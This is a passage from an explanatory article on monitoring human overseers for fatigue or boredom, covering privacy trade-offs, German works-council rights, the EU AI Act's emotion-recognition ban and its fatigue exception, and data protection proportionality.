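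### Watching the overseer

These substitutes vary in how much they reveal about a person. A delay until morning reveals nothing. Planted requests and approval times show how someone works, and a manager could use them to rank staff as easily as to protect customers. A daily reaction test might reveal an illness or a pregnancy that disturbs sleep. A camera that watches for drowsiness also films the room, which matters more when someone works from home than at a German control station.

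In Germany, a works council, which represents a company's employees, has a say over technical systems that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The council could agree to planted requests on the condition, for instance, that managers see only team results. That would protect individuals, but the company could no longer use the results to tell a particular person to take a break.

The AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the postponement of the high-risk duties did not lift it. It does not cover fatigue detection. According to the Act's introductory text, emotions do not include physical states such as pain or fatigue, so systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents, for example, are not covered. An employer could therefore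 use a camera to detect drooping eyelids in an overseer.

The boundary is awkward for this kind of work because overseers can fail through boredom as well as tiredness. A system that infers from a person's face that he is bored or frustrated may well fall under the ban, even if its purpose is to offer him a break. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also count the way a person types as biometric data, so inferring frustration from typing does not avoid the ban. Under the guidelines, the safety exception is narrow and does not allow general monitoring of stress at work.

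Employers have obligations even when fatigue detection is permitted. An AI system that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour can itself count as high-risk, in which case the employer would eventually have to assign a competent person to oversee it. European data protection law also requires the monitoring to be necessary and proportionate, so a company that wanted to film Ellen at home would have to explain why the database change could not wait until morning.
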